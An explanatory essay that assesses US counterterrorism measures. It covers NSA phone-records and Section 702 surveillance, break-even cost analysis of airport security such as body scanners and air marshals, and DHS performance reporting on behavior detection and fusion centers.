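The case that phone records helped start was against Basaaly Moalin, a San Diego cabdriver who sent about $8,500 to the Somali militant group al-Shabaab in 2007 and 2008. NSA analysts found that a San Diego number had been in contact with someone linked to the group, and they gave the number to the FBI in October 2007.

The FBI did not start wiretapping Moalin until December. Bergen and colleagues thought this delay undermined the government's argument that it needed bulk records to save time. Senator Ron Wyden argued that the NSA could have obtained the relevant records with a court order, which is plausible because analysts already had a suspicious number to ask about.

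In 2020 a federal appeals court that had reviewed the classified record ruled that the phone program had broken the law. The judges upheld the convictions of Moalin and his three co-defendants because they found that the phone records had not tainted the trial evidence. They added that any contrary impression created by officials' public statements was inconsistent with the classified record. No attack would have followed in any case, because Moalin was raising money and had no plot.

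The NSA publicly identified only two other cases. One was David Headley's plan to attack a Danish newspaper. ProPublica concluded that a British tip had led the authorities to Headley, and several people, including two of his wives, had warned the US government about him years earlier. The other was a supposed plot against the New York Stock Exchange. One of three men who had sent money to al-Qaeda figures had scouted the building and written a one-page report, which prosecutors called "rudimentary and of limited use."

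### Verdicts from reviewers with access to secrets

The four public cases might not be typical of the 54, but Obama's review group had access to classified information. Geoffrey Stone, a law professor in the group, called the difference between the two programs "night and day." The group concluded that phone records were "not essential to preventing attacks" and that the government could readily have obtained them in time with conventional court orders. It was persuaded that Section 702 played an important part in preventing attacks, though it could not say precisely how many investigations would have turned out differently without it.

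A month later, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a bipartisan agency that reviews counterterrorism programs for the president and Congress, published its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014). Its members had received classified briefings and watched the NSA demonstrate the phone program. They found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation, and no case at all in which it had directly helped to uncover an unknown plot or disrupt an attack. Three of the five members called for the program to end, partly because they considered it illegal.

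In its separate report on Section 702, published in July 2014, the Board unanimously found the program valuable and effective. Section 702 information first alerted the government to an unknown terrorist or plot in about 30 of the cases the Board reviewed, and supported an existing investigation in about 20 others. Around 40 of the cases involved only people and plots abroad, which helps explain why New America, working from American cases, saw so little of the program's effect.

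Reviewers who had read the same kinds of secret files rejected one program and endorsed the other, which suggests that they were not simply hostile to surveillance or deferring to the agencies. The Board gave good evidence of what Section 702 added, but discovering a plot is not the same as preventing an attack, and the Board did not estimate how many of the plots would otherwise have succeeded.

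### What defenders of the phone program replied

Defenders of the surveillance argued that the best evidence had to stay secret. In a December 2013 ruling that upheld the phone program, Judge William Pauley wrote that offering examples was a "dangerous stratagem" because it revealed intelligence methods. Agencies have also sometimes hidden how a case began. Bergen and colleagues doubted that the government would conceal major successes while the program's survival was at stake. Secrecy is a fair objection to studies based on public records, but not to the findings of the review group or the Board, which had access to classified information.

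The NSA's general counsel, Rajesh De, told the Board that a single tool rarely uncovers or stops a plot. Erwin thought this was a fair description of intelligence work but pointed out that it could be used to justify even a useless program. The subway case shows that one tool's role can sometimes be clearly identified. Investigators can credit the emails with a critical lead even though the British had supplied the address.

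**Ruling out threats.** If a search showed that a terrorist abroad had no contacts in the United States, investigators could spend their time elsewhere. A count of foiled plots would not include this benefit. The Board's majority accepted that such results had some value, but questioned whether the public should accept the collection of everyone's phone records to help in cases with no threat to the country. The agencies could have measured the benefit by recording how often a negative result let them close a line of inquiry and how often that result was wrong.

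**Deterrence.** Surveillance could also prevent attacks without producing a case file, if people who fear the NSA will trace their calls abandon their plans or communicate too slowly to carry them out. But the phone program was secret until June 2013, so before then it could deter only those who already suspected it existed. Many of them would have feared ordinary wiretaps anyway. A plotter who switches to couriers or encrypted messages may also become harder to catch.

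Rachel Brand, one of the Board's two dissenters, argued that a preventive program should be judged over the longer term, not only by whether it has already stopped an unknown attack. The other dissenter, Elisebeth Collins Cook, also disputed the majority's analysis of the program's effectiveness, Rappler reported. The Board's search for successes covered about seven years. If there were a 5% chance each year of a major plot that only phone records could uncover, there would still be about a 70% chance (0.95⁷) of no such plot in that time.

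Brand's argument is therefore serious, but it depends on whether such plots exist. Officials offered the September 11 attacks as their example. In 2000 the hijacker Khalid al-Mihdhar called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego. The NSA was monitoring the safe house but did not identify him as a caller inside the United States. Robert Mueller, then director of the FBI, testified that the phone program would have revealed the San Diego number.

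Erwin replied that the government had already had better chances to find al-Mihdhar. The CIA knew that he was linked to al-Qaeda and had an American visa, but did not tell the FBI until shortly before the attacks. He also rented a room from an FBI informant. The commission that investigated the attacks listed ten missed operational opportunities concerning al-Mihdhar and a fellow hijacker, and gaps in NSA phone collection were not among them. A congressional inquiry gave these gaps more weight. Phone records could have helped, but only if agencies that had failed to act on several other leads had acted on this one.

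### A narrower program at $100 million

Congress ended bulk collection in 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could obtain those within two steps of a suspicious number with a court's approval. The agency suspended this narrower program in early 2019 after problems with the accuracy and legality of the data it received.

The Oversight Board's February 2020 review of the program reported that it had cost about $100 million over roughly four years and had contributed to 15 intelligence reports. Two of these gave the FBI information it did not already have. In one case, agents looked into a person and decided that no further action was warranted. In the other, they opened a foreign intelligence investigation.

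Each report with unique information therefore cost about $50 million. Counting only what the FBI did not already know is a much better measure than counting every case to which a program "contributed." The NSA itself said that 4 of the 12 cases credited to the earlier phone program had produced nothing of operational value to the FBI. The Board found no sign that any of the useful reports led to the prevention of a major attack, which could have justified the cost. Congress let the authority expire in March 2020.

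### The Section 702 dispute since 2023

Section 702 survived, and the argument moved from whether the government should collect foreigners' messages to whether it should need a court's permission to search them for information about Americans. In the Board's 2023 review, all five members agreed that the program was valuable, according to The Washington Times (2023), but that did not establish the value of every use of the messages. Three members recommended that a court review each search for an American, and the other two refused to sign the report. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors tighter limits, has highlighted the Board's statement that the FBI had "struggled" to give examples of the unique value of these searches in criminal investigations.

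Congress renewed the program for two years in April 2024 and put stricter FBI procedures into law, but did not require warrants. By the government's count, FBI searches for Americans fell 95%, from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The true fall is uncertain. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can’t quit — and can’t explain* (2026) describes an FBI filtering tool that let analysts view Americans' messages without the system recording a search. This uncertainty makes it harder to use the fall to learn what the searches had been contributing.

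As the next deadline approached, officials again relied on measures of use and selected successes. According to the US Intelligence Community's *FISA 702* (2026), 63% of articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. This shows that the program is a major source, but not how often the information changed a decision or whether another source could have supplied it.

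The main new success was a foiled plot against a 2024 Taylor Swift concert in Austria. The CIA declassified Section 702's role in April 2026, during the campaign for renewal, and said that the program had "helped thwart" the attack (Savage and Barnes 2026). By June, IBTimes UK's *The Spy Law That Stopped a Taylor Swift Concert Attack* had given the program sole credit in its headline, much as members of Congress had done in 2013. According to the official account, the information enabled police to identify, monitor and arrest the plotters. If so, the program added a great deal, but outsiders don't know what other leads, if any, the police had, so they cannot judge whether the police would have found the plotters anyway.

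Renewal failed for reasons that had little to do with such evidence. Many Democrats objected to Donald Trump's choice of a temporary intelligence chief, and some Republicans wanted a warrant requirement. On June 11, 2026, the House voted 218 to 198 against a three-week extension, which needed a two-thirds majority, and Section 702 lapsed the next day. Members of both parties had warned of grave danger, but Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) describes how the urgency then faded.

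Collection never stopped, so the quiet that followed is not evidence that the country can do without the program. The surveillance court had approved another year of it in March, and the law lets existing approvals run until they expire. By November 18, negotiators had not decided whether to attach a renewal to the annual defense bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Brennan Center calculates that the current approval ends on March 17, 2027. If Congress has not acted by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains, and there were 349,823 targets in 2025.

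## Airport security and break-even analysis

The Oversight Board could calculate the cost of each useful report from the phone program, but not how many attacks the reports had prevented. Break-even analysis avoids this problem by calculating how many attacks a measure would have to prevent to justify its cost. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, used the method to argue that the United States had spent far too much on security after September 11, 2001. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, later used it to defend its body scanners.

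### The formula

Suppose a security measure costs *C* a year. Without it, *p* attacks would succeed in an average year, and each would cause a loss of *L*, with deaths, damage and lost business all converted into dollars. The measure removes a share *r* of that expected loss, by stopping attacks or by limiting the damage. This share is its *risk reduction*. The measure is worth its cost if

- p × L × r ≥ C.

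An analyst who doesn't know *p* can solve for the lowest value that would justify the measure, and an analyst who doesn't know *r* can do the same:

- break-even p = C ÷ (L × r)
- break-even r = C ÷ (p × L)

A shopping center might pay $200,000 a year for night guards to prevent arson. If a fire would cost $5 million and the guards would prevent 40% of fires, they are worth hiring when there would otherwise be at least one fire every ten years. If the owner expects a fire only every 20 years, the guards would have to prevent 80% of them. With one fire every 50 years, they would have to prevent 200%, so even guards who stopped every fire would not be worth the money.

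A simpler figure is C ÷ L, the number of attacks the measure must prevent each year to break even. The guards would have to prevent one fire every 25 years. C ÷ L doesn't depend on *r*, and it is always smaller than the break-even *p* because no measure stops everything. People, including some of the analysts who calculate these two figures, often confuse them.

### 1,667 attacks a year

Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Terror, Security, and Money*, estimated that by 2009 the United States was spending $75 billion a year more on domestic security than before September 11. About $50 billion of the increase was federal spending on homeland security, $15 billion was for intelligence, and $10 billion came from state and local governments. They left out private spending, travelers' time and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. As a typical attack they took the car bomb that failed to explode in New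 York's Times Square in 2010, and they put the loss from such an attack at $100 million, which they considered high. They assumed a risk reduction of 45%. The break-even number of attacks is then

- $75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) ≈ 1,667 a year.

In their abstract, Mueller and Stewart wrote that the new spending would have to stop 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day. This overstates their result. They had assumed that older security measures and a more watchful public already removed 50% of the risk, and that the new spending removed another 45%, leaving 5%. So 1,667 is the number of attacks that would succeed without any security. The older measures and the public would stop about 833 of them, the new spending would stop 750, and about 83 would succeed. The new spending therefore has to stop about two attacks a day, the figure Mueller and Stewart later gave in *Responsible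 Counterterrorism Policy* (2014).

The assumed loss matters more than this slip. In a journal article published the same year, *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, Mueller and Stewart (2014) raised the loss from a Times Square bombing to about $500 million. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 had killed three people, but the search for the bombers lasted nearly four days, businesses closed and visitors stayed away. With a risk reduction of 50%, this judgment about the indirect costs of one kind of attack cut the break-even number by more than 80%, to 300 attacks a year, of which the new spending would have to prevent 150.

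Larger attacks lower it much further. The table uses the losses from the two papers and keeps the cost at $75 billion and the risk reduction at 45%.

| Scale of attack | Assumed loss | Attacks that would succeed with no security | Attacks the new spending must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times Square, 2011 estimate | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 750 a year |
| Times Square or Boston, 2014 estimate | $500 million | 333 a year | 150 a year |
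| London bombings of 2005 | $5 billion | 33 a year | 15 a year |
| September 11 | $200 billion | One every 14 months | One every 2.7 years |
| Nuclear bomb in central New York | $5 trillion | One every 30 years | One every 67 years |

Judging whether these rates are believable requires evidence from outside the formula. Mueller and Stewart counted 54 cases since September 11 in which Islamist terrorists planned or carried out violence in the United States. The match with the NSA's 54 is a coincidence. The attackers killed 19 people in about twelve years. If every one of the 54 cases had ended in a $500 million attack, the losses would have averaged $2.25 billion a year, or 3% of the new spending. Adding a second September 11 to the same twelve years would raise the average to about $19 billion, only a quarter of the new spending.

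Mueller and Stewart doubted that officials know of many plots they have kept secret, because police agencies have generally been eager to publicize the plots they stop. They cited the reporter Dana Priest, who had often heard claims about secret successes and asked agencies for examples, even in general terms, but received none. There were also few plots in the months after September 11, before most of the new security measures were in place, which suggests that fear of those measures was not what kept people from plotting.

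This is a strong case against the $75 billion as a whole. It doesn't show which parts of the spending were wasteful, and Mueller and Stewart accepted that some measures could pass the test.

### Cockpit doors, air marshals and body scanners

The FBI's counterterrorism work, which cost about $3 billion a year, might pass a break-even test. Mueller and Stewart assumed that it removed 90% of the risk. It would then break even if an attack on the scale of September 11 would otherwise happen once every 60 years. They allowed that some readers would find that rate plausible.

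Analysts can also compare measures without knowing how common attacks are. If two measures protect against the same attack, *p* and *L* are the same for both, so the better buy is the one that reduces more risk per dollar. Hardened cockpit doors do well on this test because the airline pays for a door once and it protects every flight the plane makes. In 2011 Mueller and Stewart wrote that the doors might be cost-effective and that air marshals, the armed officers who travel on some flights, were not. By 2014 they thought the doors "certainly" appeared cost-effective, along with a program that trains pilots to carry guns.

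Air marshals cost about $1.2 billion a year in the early 2010s. Secondary barriers, which block the way to the cockpit when the crew opens the hardened door, would have cost about $13.5 million a year for the whole US fleet. The September 11 hijackers used four planes, so a single hijacked plane might cause a quarter of the loss from those attacks, or $50 billion. To break even, the barriers would have to prevent one such attack every 3,700 years, and the marshals one every 42 years.

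To justify their cost, marshals would have to prevent one attack every 42 years, but they can only remove the risk that other layers of security leave. Suppose that hardened doors, and passengers who now fight back, would defeat 90% of hijackings, and that marshals would defeat half of the rest. The marshals then remove only 5% of the original risk, so they would justify their cost only if hijackers attempted a September 11-style attack about every two years. Mueller and Stewart judged that marshals and body scanners each added negligible protection beyond the alternatives, although together they cost nearly as much as all the FBI's counterterrorism work.

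Cockpit doors do not stop bombs. Body scanners are used mainly because they may find plastic explosives under a passenger's clothes, which metal detectors cannot do. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) expected the scanners to cost $1.2 billion a year by 2014. They assumed that a bombing would cost $2 billion to $50 billion and that scanners would reduce the risk by 5% to 10%, then ran a simulation that drew many combinations of values from these ranges. On average, the scanners broke even only if more than one attack every two years would otherwise start from a US airport. To be 90% certain that scanners were worth the money, an official would have to expect 1.6 to 3.3 such attacks a year.

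### The government's own calculation

TSA began installing scanners in 2008. In 2011 a federal court ordered the agency to invite public comment on them, and it published a proposed rule in 2013. One commenter recommended that TSA either estimate how much the scanners reduced risk or provide a break-even analysis, and the agency added a break-even analysis to the final rule, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016). TSA considered attacks in which a bomber destroyed one of five types of airliner and killed everyone aboard. It valued each life at $9.1 million, added the price of the aircraft and the emergency response, and divided the total by the scanners' yearly cost of about $205 million. By TSA's estimate, the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5 to 24 years to break even, depending on the aircraft.

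TSA's figure measures something different from Stewart and Mueller's one attack every two years, so it may not be the much easier test it appears to be. TSA calculates the number of attacks that scanners must prevent, C ÷ L, while Stewart and Mueller calculate the number that would succeed without scanners, which also depends on *r*. TSA's published analysis contains no estimate of *r*, so its figure cannot be used to work out how large the threat would have to be.

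TSA had a secret estimate in its 2011 report *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) for the Procurement of Advanced Imaging Technology (AIT)*, which a government panel declassified in 2024 with many passages blacked out. The report used a computer model of attackers and checkpoints. Assuming no improvement in the technology, it estimated that scanners would reduce the success of body-bomb attacks by 21% for skilled attackers and 48% for unskilled ones. The last three columns below combine the losses in the 2016 rule with these estimates and with 7.5%, the middle of Stewart and Mueller's range.

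| Aircraft destroyed | Loss | Scanners must prevent one attack every | Attacks needed without scanners, if r = 48% | If r = 21% | If r = 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737-700 | $1.1 billion | 5.3 years | One every 2.5 years | One every 13 months | One every 5 months |
| Airbus A320 | $1.3 billion | 6.4 years | One every 3.1 years | One every 16 months | One every 6 months |
| Boeing 737-800 | $1.4 billion | 7.0 years | One every 3.4 years | One every 18 months | One every 6 months |
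| Boeing 777-200 | $2.8 billion | 13.6 years | One every 6.5 years | One every 2.9 years | One every 12 months |
| Airbus A380 | $4.8 billion | 23.5 years | One every 11 years | One every 4.9 years | One every 21 months |

For the three smaller aircraft, which are the common ones on domestic routes, scanners are worth their cost only if bombers would otherwise destroy an airliner every one to three years, even using TSA's estimates of *r*. TSA listed four incidents as evidence of the threat: a shoe bomb in 2001, an underwear bomb in 2009, two bombs in printer cartridges in 2010, and another underwear bomb in 2012. Scanners at American checkpoints would not have screened any of these bombs, because the first two bombers boarded in Europe, the cartridges traveled as cargo, and the last bomb never reached a plane.

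The 21% may also be too generous. The secret analysis assumed that skilled attackers would look for a lane without a scanner, so their chance of meeting one would be near zero until TSA finished installing them. The analysts planned for 1,800 machines, but there were only about 793 according to the final rule. When a commenter pointed out that a bomber could choose an airport without scanners, TSA replied that it placed them where the risk was highest.

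Other details favor the scanners. The rule leaves out the economic damage that would follow a bombing. Stewart and Mueller's cost estimate for 2014 was also far too high, at $1.2 billion compared with $188 million in TSA's accounts. Using TSA's figure of $205 million with their other assumptions lowers the break-even rate from one attack every two years to about one every twelve.

The rule therefore leaves readers to judge nearly everything except the cost: how often bombers would try, how many of them only a scanner would stop, and how badly the economy would suffer. TSA said its information on effectiveness had to stay classified. In *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposed rule, Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013) had argued that an agency can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical secrets. The partial release in 2024 supports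 their argument, because an attacker can learn little about how to beat the machine from a percentage like 21%.

Some commenters had also noted that nobody had carried out a successful attack from a US airport since September 11, including in the years before scanners. TSA answered that the lack of successful attacks "actually lends support to the opposite conclusion." But there were also no such attacks from 2002 to 2006, before TSA began trying out scanners, so the absence of attacks is very weak evidence for either side.

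### The end of shoe removal

Officials rarely withdraw a security measure, because an attack soon afterward could end their careers. In 2006, TSA began requiring passengers to take off their shoes in response to the 2001 shoe bomb, but by 2014 it had exempted children under 13, people over 74 and members of its trusted-traveler program. Mueller and Stewart noted that the public had accepted these and other relaxations without any drop in air travel.

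In July 2025 Kristi Noem, the secretary of homeland security, ended the requirement for nearly everyone else. She said that better screening technology and other layers of security had made it unnecessary, and that lines would move faster. In the formula's terms, she was arguing that the rule's *r* had shrunk and that its *C* included passengers' time.

TSA valued 150 seconds of a passenger's time at $1.88, and its 2011 analysis implied about 630 million screened passengers a year. If taking off shoes added ten seconds per passenger, the delay cost about $79 million a year. On TSA's figures for the loss of an airliner, the shoe rule would have had to prevent one bombing every 14 to 61 years to break even. That is a demanding test for a rule that covers a single hiding place, especially once other equipment can check shoes.

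### The value of a life, fear and risk aversion

Some people object to putting a price on lives. Mueller and Stewart replied that every safety budget does so implicitly, and that money spent on an expensive way of saving lives can't be spent on a cheaper one. They listed US rules that cost $140,000 per life saved for seat belts and air bags, $187 million for a ban on asbestos, and far more for some others. Their earlier report, *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, estimated that the new federal security spending cost between $64 million and $600 million per life saved, when regulators typically aimed for $1 million to $10 million.

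A study for the Department of Homeland Security suggested valuing a life at about $7 million, and perhaps twice that when terrorists are the threat. At $14 million, the roughly $100 billion a year spent on domestic counterterrorism would have to save about 7,100 lives a year to break even. Mueller and Stewart compared this with the Los Angeles police, whose $1.3 billion budget would break even at about 185 lives saved a year, using the lower value. The city had about 300 murders a year and a similar number of traffic deaths, so there could easily be 185 more deaths a year without the police. Doubling the value of a life at most halves the break-even figure, so a measure that falls short by a factor of ten would still fall short.

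Fear and economic disruption can change the result far more. Of the roughly $200 billion lost on September 11, deaths accounted for about $20 billion, physical damage for $30 billion, and lost economic output for most of the rest. These indirect losses are hard to predict. The shootings at Fort Hood, Texas, in 2009 killed 13 people but had little economic effect, while the Boston bombing killed three and disrupted a city for days. If a bombed airliner would cost $50 billion, the top of Stewart and Mueller's range, the scanners would break even by preventing one attack every 244 years. Whether they are worth their price can therefore depend on how the public would react to a bombing.

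Mueller and Stewart replied that part of this loss is self-inflicted, and that the cheapest counterterrorism measure is not to overreact. They also rejected the argument that security spending is worthwhile because it can prevent a costly war, since the United States paid for both security and war after September 11. Their advice not to overreact is good for governments but less useful for estimating *L*, because officials cannot decide whether people will be afraid to fly.

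Airport security also causes losses. Mueller and Stewart cited an estimate that airport delays after 2001 caused about 500 extra road deaths a year because more people drove instead of flying. TSA replied that the study behind the estimate predated the scanners and concerned much larger changes, such as screening all checked bags.

A related objection is that governments should pay extra to avoid a disaster, as households pay more for fire insurance than their average loss from fires. Mueller and Stewart held that officials should be risk-neutral, weighing each possible loss only by its size and probability, as federal budget guidance recommends. They added that the agencies regulating nuclear power and pollution are far less risk-averse than those in homeland security. Their position is convincing for airliners, because a $5 billion loss would not ruin the United States the way a fire could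 ruin a household. A $5 trillion loss might do lasting damage, so some extra caution is reasonable for that kind of risk.

### Rare catastrophes

Break-even analysis is also least helpful for nuclear attacks. The break-even rate is one bomb every 30 years, or 3.3% a year, and almost all evidence about small attacks is irrelevant to it. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 81 years since 1945, but the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/81, or 3.7% a year, so the record alone cannot rule out the break-even rate. Experts can argue that the true rate is far lower because a bomb is so hard to obtain, but that argument relies on knowledge of bombs and terrorist groups rather than on the record.

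Mueller and Stewart replied more convincingly that anyone worried about nuclear terrorism should spend money on preventing it, for example by securing nuclear material. Guards, barriers and airport scanners would do little to stop a nuclear bomb. If the $75 billion reduced the nuclear risk by 1% instead of 45%, it would break even only if terrorists would otherwise destroy a city center three times every two years. If *L* is the loss from the worst imaginable attack, *r* has to be the reduction in the risk of that same attack.

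Each row of Mueller and Stewart's table considers only one kind of attack, but a country faces all of them at once, so the fair test is to add up p × L × r for every kind. Suppose that, without the new spending, there would be 20 attacks costing $100 million each and one attack on the scale of the London bombings every year, a September 11 every ten years, and a nuclear bomb every thousand years. The expected loss would be $2 billion + $5 billion + $20 billion + $5 billion, or $32 billion a year. Even perfect security would be worth less than half of the $75 billion. The conclusion would reverse only if we expected far more attacks or a much higher chance of a nuclear one.

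### Displacement and invented numbers

The formula counts an attack as prevented if it does not happen at the protected target, but the attacker may go elsewhere. One commenter argued that scanners would only redirect attacks, and TSA replied, correctly, that the existence of other targets was no reason to leave aircraft unprotected. An analyst still has to subtract the harm done at the new target from the scanners' benefit. If scanners turn a $1.3 billion airliner bombing into a $100 million shooting, they keep more than 90% of their benefit, but they may have no benefit if the bomber instead kills as many people in the checkpoint line. TSA's secret analysis discussed such shifts in an appendix but assumed a constant threat in its main results.

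Mueller and Stewart thought that a determined terrorist would have little trouble finding another target, and noted that American plotters tended to choose military recruiting offices over well-guarded bases. This was one reason they preferred the FBI, whose investigations can stop a plot whatever its target.

The method's most serious weakness is that analysts often have no measurement of *r*. Mueller and Stewart's 45% came from judgment, including their view that most would-be terrorists are incompetent and that governments usually adopt the cheapest effective measures first. They defended the figure as deliberately generous to the spending they were criticizing. Their conclusion about the $75 billion holds for any value of *r*, because even with a risk reduction of 100%, the spending would break even only if there would otherwise be 750 attacks a year on the scale of Times Square, at their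 original estimate of the loss.

It does not work for body scanners, because the assumed range of 5% to 10% was unfavorable to the scanners. TSA's model produced figures two to ten times as high, but those came from simulated attackers, so they are not measurements either. Covert tests, in which testers try to smuggle weapons past the screeners, can provide better evidence of how often a checkpoint detects a bomb, though not of whom it deters.

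### When a break-even figure settles the question

A break-even figure is decisive when it is far outside the range the evidence supports, even when every reasonable assumption favors the other side. The $75 billion increase fails decisively if the threat consists mostly of small bombings and shootings. The secondary cockpit barriers pass decisively, provided they work. They are so cheap that preventing one crash in a thousand years would pay for them several times over, so they are worth buying whether the real risk is one crash in 50 years or one in 500.

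The break-even figure is much less decisive when it falls within the range that informed people still dispute, such as one September 11 every 60 years. On this test, someone who sees that attack as a freak event will reject the FBI's budget, while someone who expects another within a lifetime will approve it. The calculation doesn't resolve their disagreement, but it shows that they disagree about how often to expect such an attack.

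A measure that passes the break-even test is not necessarily the best use of the money. Air marshals might break even on optimistic assumptions and still be a poor choice if the FBI could prevent more harm with the same $1.2 billion. A budget can also break even overall while its last billion dollars achieves almost nothing, because agencies tend to buy the most useful protection first.

Body scanners remain disputed because the break-even rate ranges from one attack every few months to one every century or more, depending on the assumed loss and risk reduction. TSA could narrow that range by testing its machines and publishing a broad estimate of *r*. But it cannot learn from checkpoint tests how many bombers would have come without the scanners.

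## How US homeland security agencies report their performance

American security agencies must publish figures on their performance every year. The Government Performance and Results Act of 1993, which Congress revised in 2010, requires federal agencies to set measurable goals in advance and report how their results compared. An agency that misses a goal must explain why and what it plans to do about it. The law calls for a balance of output and outcome measures, but agencies don't have to show that they caused the outcomes they report. A 2018 law comes closer to requiring this, since large agencies must now publish a yearly plan for evaluating their programs. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes TSA, put one in an appendix to its *FY 2020-2022 Annual Performance Report* (2021).

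Congress itself chose the measures for border security. The law lists 43, including estimates of how many people cross without being detected, according to HSToday's *DHS Border Metrics Continue to Show Gaps in Accuracy and Statutory Alignment*. When DHS submitted its 2023 figures in January 2025, it covered 40 of the measures but departed from the legal definitions for 19 of them, HSToday reported. For part of one measure, for example, it used only Coast Guard data when the law also required data from other agencies.

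### Five measures from the latest reports

The first measure in the table comes from DHS's newest annual performance report, published in spring 2026 and covered in FedScoop's *ICE credits technology, data-sharing for exceeding arrest goals*. The other four come from the performance highlights in DHS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026).

| Measure | Result | Type | What a good score shows | What it leaves open |
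|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration arrests of people with criminal convictions or pending charges | 167,651, up 106% in a year | Output | Officers arrested more people | Whether crime fell, and how serious the offenses were |
| Passengers screened by TSA | Over 900 million, with waits within TSA's standards | Output | Checkpoints kept up with demand | How many weapons got through |
| Vulnerable computer systems apparently fixed after a government warning | 52% of about 920 | Output, though close to the outcome | Many owners probably acted | Whether they would have acted anyway, and whether anyone would have attacked |
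| Ransomware recovery costs avoided | $1.4 billion | Modeled outcome | Warnings may have prevented large losses | How many of the intrusions would have become full attacks |
| Illegal border crossings | Down 93% from May 2024 to May 2025 | Outcome | Far fewer people crossed | How much of the fall DHS caused |

The border figure is the table's only direct measure of an outcome, but it has no comparison group. Monthly Border Patrol counts at the southwest border fell from about 118,000 in May 2024 to about 47,000 in December, before the Trump administration took office, and to below 9,000 by May 2025. About two-thirds of the fall therefore came before the policies that DHS credits for it.

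DHS sent more than 800 warnings to organizations whose networks showed early signs of a ransomware attack, in which an intruder locks a victim's data until the victim pays. The savings figure of $1.4 billion, or up to $1.75 million per warning, depends on what would have happened without the warnings. Some organizations would have noticed the intruder themselves, and others may have ignored the message. If one warning in five stopped an attack, each of those attacks would have had to cost about $8.75 million for the savings to reach $1.4 billion.

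The Secret Service, also part of DHS, reported a similar saving. Its agents inspected about 30,000 card readers in shops, found 210 illegal devices that copy benefit cards, and estimated that they had prevented $218 million in fraud, or about $1 million per device. If agents had chosen the shops at random, they could also have estimated the base rate of compromised readers at about 0.7%, then repeated the inspections a year later to see whether the problem was shrinking.

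### Behavior detection officers

In 2007 TSA began posting officers at airports to look for passengers whose behavior suggested stress, fear or deception. They gave passengers points for each sign on a list. Officers questioned and searched passengers with enough points, and called in the police for those with higher scores. By 2013 the program had cost about $900 million, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2013).

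At 49 airports over two years, the program's officers referred about 61,000 passengers for extra screening and passed about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The reasons for arrest included outstanding warrants, drugs and false documents. These arrests don't show that the officers could recognize a terrorist, and screening 61,000 passengers at random would also have led to some arrests.

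GAO looked for evidence that the behavioral signs could reveal deception. It examined four meta-analyses, which combined the results of more than 400 studies from the previous 60 years. People trying to spot deception from behavior were right about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Screening that is only slightly more accurate than chance is nearly useless against a rare threat. Suppose that one passenger in 10 million is an attacker, and that officers are right 54% of the time about attackers and innocent passengers alike. A flagged passenger would then be about 1.17 times (0.54/0.46) as likely to be an attacker as the average passenger, which is a chance of about 1 in 8.5 million. Officers would also flag 46% of innocent passengers. Real officers flagged far fewer people, so they may have reacted only to the clearest signs and been more accurate as a result.

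A 2011 DHS validation study compared passengers whom officers had picked for their behavior with passengers picked at random. TSA said that officers were nine times as likely as random selection to identify a high-risk traveler. The basic design was good because the random group showed what ordinary searches would find. But the officers knew which passengers had been picked for their behavior, so they could have searched them more thoroughly. The study also counted false documents, banned items and arrests as signs of high risk, and most people with a false document are not planning to attack an airplane. GAO concluded that flaws in the method limited the study's usefulness. It also found that some officers made no referrals in 160 hours of work while others made as many as 26, which suggests that they did not apply the list of suspicious behaviors in the same way.

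GAO recommended that TSA limit funding for its behavior detection program until it had scientific evidence. DHS refused, partly because it disagreed with GAO's analysis of the signs officers looked for, so GAO took the matter to Congress. One reasonable objection to GAO's evidence is that volunteers who lie in a laboratory have little to lose, so a terrorist might give more away. TSA had years to test that idea, but when GAO checked a revised list in 2017, it found valid evidence for only 8 of the 36 signs, and 175 of the 178 sources TSA had cited provided none. Around the same time, TSA stopped employing behavior detection officers as a separate job.

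### Fusion centers

After September 11, states and cities set up "fusion centers", partly funded by federal grants, where local police and federal agencies share intelligence. In October 2012 a Senate subcommittee published a two-year bipartisan investigation of them. Government Executive (2012) reported that DHS had not tracked the money properly and could say only that it had spent between $289 million and $1.4 billion since 2003.

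The investigators read the reports that DHS officers at the centers filed over 13 months in 2009 and 2010. DHS reviewers canceled 188 of the 610 drafts, often because the drafts contained nothing useful or risked breaking rules that protect civil liberties. One draft concerned a Muslim community group's list of recommended books, according to Security Magazine. DHS published 386 unclassified reports, of which only 94 had any connection to terrorism. Counting every published report would have made the centers' output of counterterrorism intelligence look about four times as large as it was.

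POGO's *Senate Report Silent on Fusion Center Reliance on Contractors* notes that senior officials called fusion centers "one of the centerpieces of our counterterrorism strategy," while another official privately described some of the centers' intelligence as "a bunch of crap."

DHS replied that the investigation was outdated and inaccurate, and that it ignored what local governments gained from working with federal intelligence officials. The last point has some merit, because a phone call that helps a detective leaves no report to count, and the centers under investigation also worked on ordinary crime. PolitiFact, checking Barack Obama's campaign promise to share more intelligence, concluded that the government had shared more but that its effectiveness was in serious doubt.

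*Anti-terror data centers criticized* (Los Angeles Times, 2012) notes that DHS also offered success stories, including the 2009 New York subway plot. Officials also cited this plot, known as the Zazi case, in support of both NSA programs. If several agencies contribute to one investigation and each counts the whole plot as its own success, the total number of plots stopped will be too high. The Senate investigators could not confirm that the centers' help was as significant as DHS claimed, or that it would not have happened without them.

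### Preparedness grants

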